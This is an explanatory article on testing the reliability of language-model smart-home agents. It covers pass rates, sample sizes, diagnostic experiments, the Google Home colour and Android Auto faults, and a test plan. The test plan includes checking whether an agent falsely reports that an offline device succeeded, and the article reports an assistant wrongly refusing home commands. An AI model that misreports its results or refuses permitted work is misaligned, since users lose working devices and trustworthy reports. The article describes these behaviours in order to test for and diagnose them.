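Home control probably resembles the customer service tasks more closely, since it has a fixed set of tools and a definite end state. That is mildly encouraging for builders. The overall score also rewards agents for taking the same steps and using the same amount of computing each time. Users don't care whether an agent lists the devices before or after reading the lamp, so builders should look mainly at the outcome measure. For each task, this measure is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. In the earlier example, agent A would score 0.64 and agent B would score 1.

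Most models coped well with tool errors and changed formats, but they differed widely in how much rewording the instructions hurt their performance. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that an agent can handle a technical fault but fail when an instruction is paraphrased. This may be partly because the faults were mild. Their software injected a fault into 20% of calls, then made up to three recovery attempts, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. By that procedure, only about 2% of calls failed for good, whereas every call to a lamp with no power fails.

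Some object to measuring reliability separately because a perfect agent would also be perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept that point but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Their reply is weaker for plain lamp commands, where the best models already do very well. But a builder who wants to raise success on those commands from 98% to 99.9% still has to know whether the same commands fail every time or failures occur at random.

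### How many tests are enough

A tester who tries a command 20 times without a failure has shown only that it probably fails less than 14% of the time. Concluding with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 trials without a failure, because an agent with a true rate of 0.1% would get through that many about 5% of the time. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4,700 trials to support the same conclusion. As a rule of thumb, when no trials fail, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is three divided by the number of trials.

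A person giving 20 commands a day would need 150 days to reach 3,000, while a computer playing a recorded request every five seconds could finish in a little over four hours. The result applies only to the commands and conditions tested, so 3,000 repetitions of "turn on the kitchen light" don't measure how reliably the agent controls the bedroom blinds.

Small samples also make it hard to compare models. In Seo and colleagues' SimuHome tests, GPT-5.1 succeeded on 43 of 50 feasible direct commands (86%), which is compatible with a true rate of about 74% to 93%. GPT-4.1 scored 84%, which is compatible with 71% to 92%, so these results don't show which model is better at direct commands. Fifty episodes are enough to show a large difference, such as 80% against 44%, but a tester would need about 2,300 trials of each version to have a good chance of distinguishing 98% from 99%.

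Collecting more responses doesn't correct for an unrepresentative sample. Horne's article on Gemini in cars included a reader poll with 598 votes, in which 29% chose "Too chatty and unreliable". A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about four points, but these voters were readers who chose to respond to a poll in an article about a fault. The option also combined two complaints.

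A tester should also read some of the failures before blaming an agent for a low score. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench* because other researchers had found errors in the rest, including wrong answer keys. On those 26, the agents were much more accurate and seemed less overconfident, because the test no longer marked correct answers wrong. SimuHome had a similar problem when it checked lights that were still fading.

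### Six explanations

Mark Riedl attributes the failures to the randomness of language models combined with the need to write exact commands. In the Digitpatrox report, he added that models sometimes "overthink" a basic command. His explanation fits Tuohy's unreliable coffee routine well. According to Riedl, nobody has really worked out how to teach a model when to be precise and when to be creative. A company could reduce the randomness everywhere, but that would also make the assistant less creative at tasks like telling bedtime stories.

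Software can avoid some of that tradeoff by using different settings for tool calls and for stories, but some variation would remain. Rabanser and colleagues set temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero wherever they could, and results still varied between runs. Even at zero, small rounding differences and the number of other requests on a server can change a model's output.

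Dhruv Jain argues that a language model will never match the accuracy of older technology at simple commands, and that the question is whether handling a wider range of requests makes up for it. His argument is strongest for an agent that interprets every request afresh, because any system that accepts unlimited phrasing will sometimes choose the wrong meaning. But Jain compares the new assistants with an older one that was "100 percent accurate", and real older assistants made mistakes. Daniel Wroclawski of Consumer Reports had found Alexa increasingly buggy before it used a language model. A product can also avoid losing accuracy on simple requests by keeping a command matcher, as Home Assistant does.

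An assistant made of several models or programs may send the same sentence to different components on different days. A command could then work on its own but fail in the middle of a conversation, as Home Assistant users reported, even if every component works well.

Faulty integration means errors in the software that connects the model to the devices. This software may give the model an outdated device list, drop a tool call or misreport the result. The best evidence for faulty integration is that Claude Opus 5's scores varied by 49 points across Dai and colleagues' harnesses.

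Devices and online services also fail on their own. On 23 July 2026, an outage left Alexa unable to connect to Ring, Amazon's brand of doorbells and security cameras (Younker, 2026, *Amazon Alexa was down*). A model that interpreted speech better would not help during such an outage. Bulbs also lose power and batteries run down, and someone with a new assistant may blame it for a lamp that was already unreliable.

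Finally, some apparent failures occur because the request, such as "turn off the kitchen", has no single right answer. Ambiguity doesn't explain Tuohy's failed coffee request well, though, because she was running a routine she had already set up.

### Experiments that separate the causes

A builder can distinguish most of these explanations by changing one part of the system at a time. The home has to return to the same starting state before each trial, because otherwise changes in the home could cause differences between trials.

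| Experiment | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the same recorded request | It fails only sometimes | Randomness, switching between models, or an unstable connection |
| Replay the same recorded request | It fails every time | A fixed fault, such as a missing device or permission |
| Type the request | It works only when typed | Speech recognition |
| Name the exact device and setting | It works only with the exact wording | An unclear request, or a model that is sensitive to wording |
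| Bypass the model by using the app | It fails there too | The platform, the network or the device |
| Swap the model and keep the other software | The failure disappears | The old model, or its fit with the software |
| Use another speaker, phone or watch | It works there | The first interface |

For example, suppose a hallway lamp fails to respond to some spoken commands. The builder plays a recorded command 20 times, and the lamp turns on 14 times. When the builder types the request or uses the app, 20 times each, the lamp turns on every time. If typing made no difference, a gap this large between the spoken and typed requests would occur only about 2% of the time. The builder should check the speech recognition before changing the model.

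Some experiments can't be interpreted without a log. For each request, the software should record the transcript, the model and version that handled it, every tool call and reply, and the device's state before and after. A builder needs the model's name to tell whether inconsistent results come from randomness in one model or from switching between two, and to check whether one model has most of the failures.

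Changing only one part can also mislead a builder when failures come from the combination of two parts. Suppose an old model completes 60% of commands with the old connecting software and 90% with new software, and a new model completes 90% with the old software. Either change removes most of the failures, so a builder who tries only one will blame the part they replaced. Testing all four combinations takes longer but shows that the old model and the old software work badly together.

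### The light-colour and Android Auto faults

In early October 2026, Google Home users could no longer change the colour of their lights by voice. According to Gangwar (2026), in *Google Home can once again change smart light colors for you*, the person who first reported the problem also couldn't change colours with the selector in the app, and their routines failed too. The fault affected lights from several manufacturers. Someone who had tried only voice commands could reasonably have blamed Gemini.

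The fault was most likely in the part of Google's platform that handles colour commands from every source. The language model is an unlikely cause, because tapping a colour in an app doesn't require it to interpret anything. A fault at one lamp maker wouldn't explain failures across several brands. Google released a fix by 7 October but didn't explain the cause. Its engineers could conceivably have introduced the fault while changing the platform to suit Gemini, but even then, replacing the model wouldn't have fixed the lights.

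The cause of the Android Auto fault in September is less clear. Gemini began refusing home commands in some people's cars, but Horne reports that one user could still give the same commands in the Gemini app, which suggests a problem with the car interface. The refusal mentioned controlling devices "through Google Maps", so the model may have received the wrong instructions or tools for the car. Other people reported failures outside Android Auto, but they may have had a different fault. To test whether the car interface was responsible, someone would have to give identical commands from one account in the car and on the phone, several times each, and compare the tool calls.

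The earlier fault on Wear OS watches fits the interface explanation better, since the same homes still responded to Gemini on phones and speakers.

### A failure that did point to the model

Evidence from SimuHome suggests that scheduling failures come more from the language model than from the agent framework. All the main tests used the ReAct pattern, so Seo and colleagues replaced it with HiAgent, a framework that gives an agent structured memory and planning for long tasks. HiAgent did better when an action had to follow an appliance's cycle or the agent had to coordinate two appliances, but worse when a request gave a time. Scheduling remained unsolved, and the researchers concluded that the main limit was the models' reasoning.

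Another experiment tested whether unclear requests explained the failures on implied wishes. When GPT-4.1 could ask clarifying questions and received corrections after it failed, its success rate rose from 44% to at most 54%, so most of the failures had another cause.

The researchers' conclusion about scheduling is reasonable but incomplete. HiAgent is only one alternative to ReAct, and GPT-4.1 recovered after being notified of failures, which shows that missing feedback was part of the problem. The high scores of newer models support their view that a better model would help, but the differences between harnesses suggest that it won't be enough by itself.

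### A test plan for a home agent

A builder could start with 100 commands that reflect what households actually ask for. Most should be plain commands for lights, timers, music and heating, because people give these most often and complain most when they fail. The rest can cover vague goals, schedules and requests the home can't carry out. The same 100 commands can then go through five kinds of test:

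| Test | How to run it | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats | Run each command ten times from the same starting state | The right devices change every time, and nothing else does |
| Paraphrases | Reword each command five ways | The result is the same as for the original |
| Offline devices | Disconnect one device that the command needs | The other devices respond, and the agent names the one that didn't |
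| Two users | Have two people give overlapping or conflicting commands | The agent follows the household's rule and doesn't mix up the requests |
| Model updates | Run the whole set again after every update | No command that used to work now fails |

Running each of the 100 commands ten times produces 1,000 results. The builder should report the average, the pass^k score and the commands with the lowest success rates, because the average can be good even if the coffee routine fails every morning. The ten results for one command tend to be similar, so these 1,000 results provide less evidence about the whole home than running 1,000 different commands once each would.

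Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase requests the way people really type, with abbreviations, missing words and self-corrections. Tests of a voice assistant need the spoken equivalent, such as "turn off the, um, the big lamp, no, the one by the sofa". Collecting some of these from real households is worthwhile, because a model imitating sloppy speech may miss some of the ways people actually talk. Every paraphrase has to keep the original meaning. "Make the lamp dimmer" is a different request from "set the lamp to 40%", so it would be unfair to count a different result as a failure.

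The disconnected device should stay offline for the whole trial so that retries can't succeed. The tester should also check whether the agent falsely reports success, ideally with a light sensor or a power meter. Once the device reconnects, the tester can repeat the command to check that the agent doesn't still report the device as unavailable.

Testing with two people can expose faults that a single tester would miss. One person can ask for the living room lights to go off, and two seconds later the other can ask to leave them on. One can change the heating, and the other can then say "undo that". The test should include voices of different ages and accents, and someone who isn't allowed to unlock the door. Evaluators can automate part of this with simulated users. *CAST* describes τ-trait, an extension of *τ-bench* that gives its simulated customers different personalities. A home version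 could include an impatient resident who repeats every request.

After an update, the builder should compare results command by command. A command that had always worked but now fails four times out of ten is a clear warning, even if the overall average hasn't moved. Small changes in the average are harder to interpret. With 1,000 runs of each version, a fall from 98% to 93% would be obvious, but a fall from 98% to 97% could easily be chance. A builder who rents a model from another company should also run the tests on a regular schedule, since the model, the platform or a lamp maker's service can change without notice. Adding a few new commands each time makes it harder to tune the agent to the test by accident.

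Most of these runs can take place in a simulator, with a smaller number on real devices to catch lost connections and slow replies. Builders should count serious mistakes separately. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide a rare disaster among many harmless successes. Builders should also hold back an update that unlocks the wrong door even once, no matter how well it controls the lamps.
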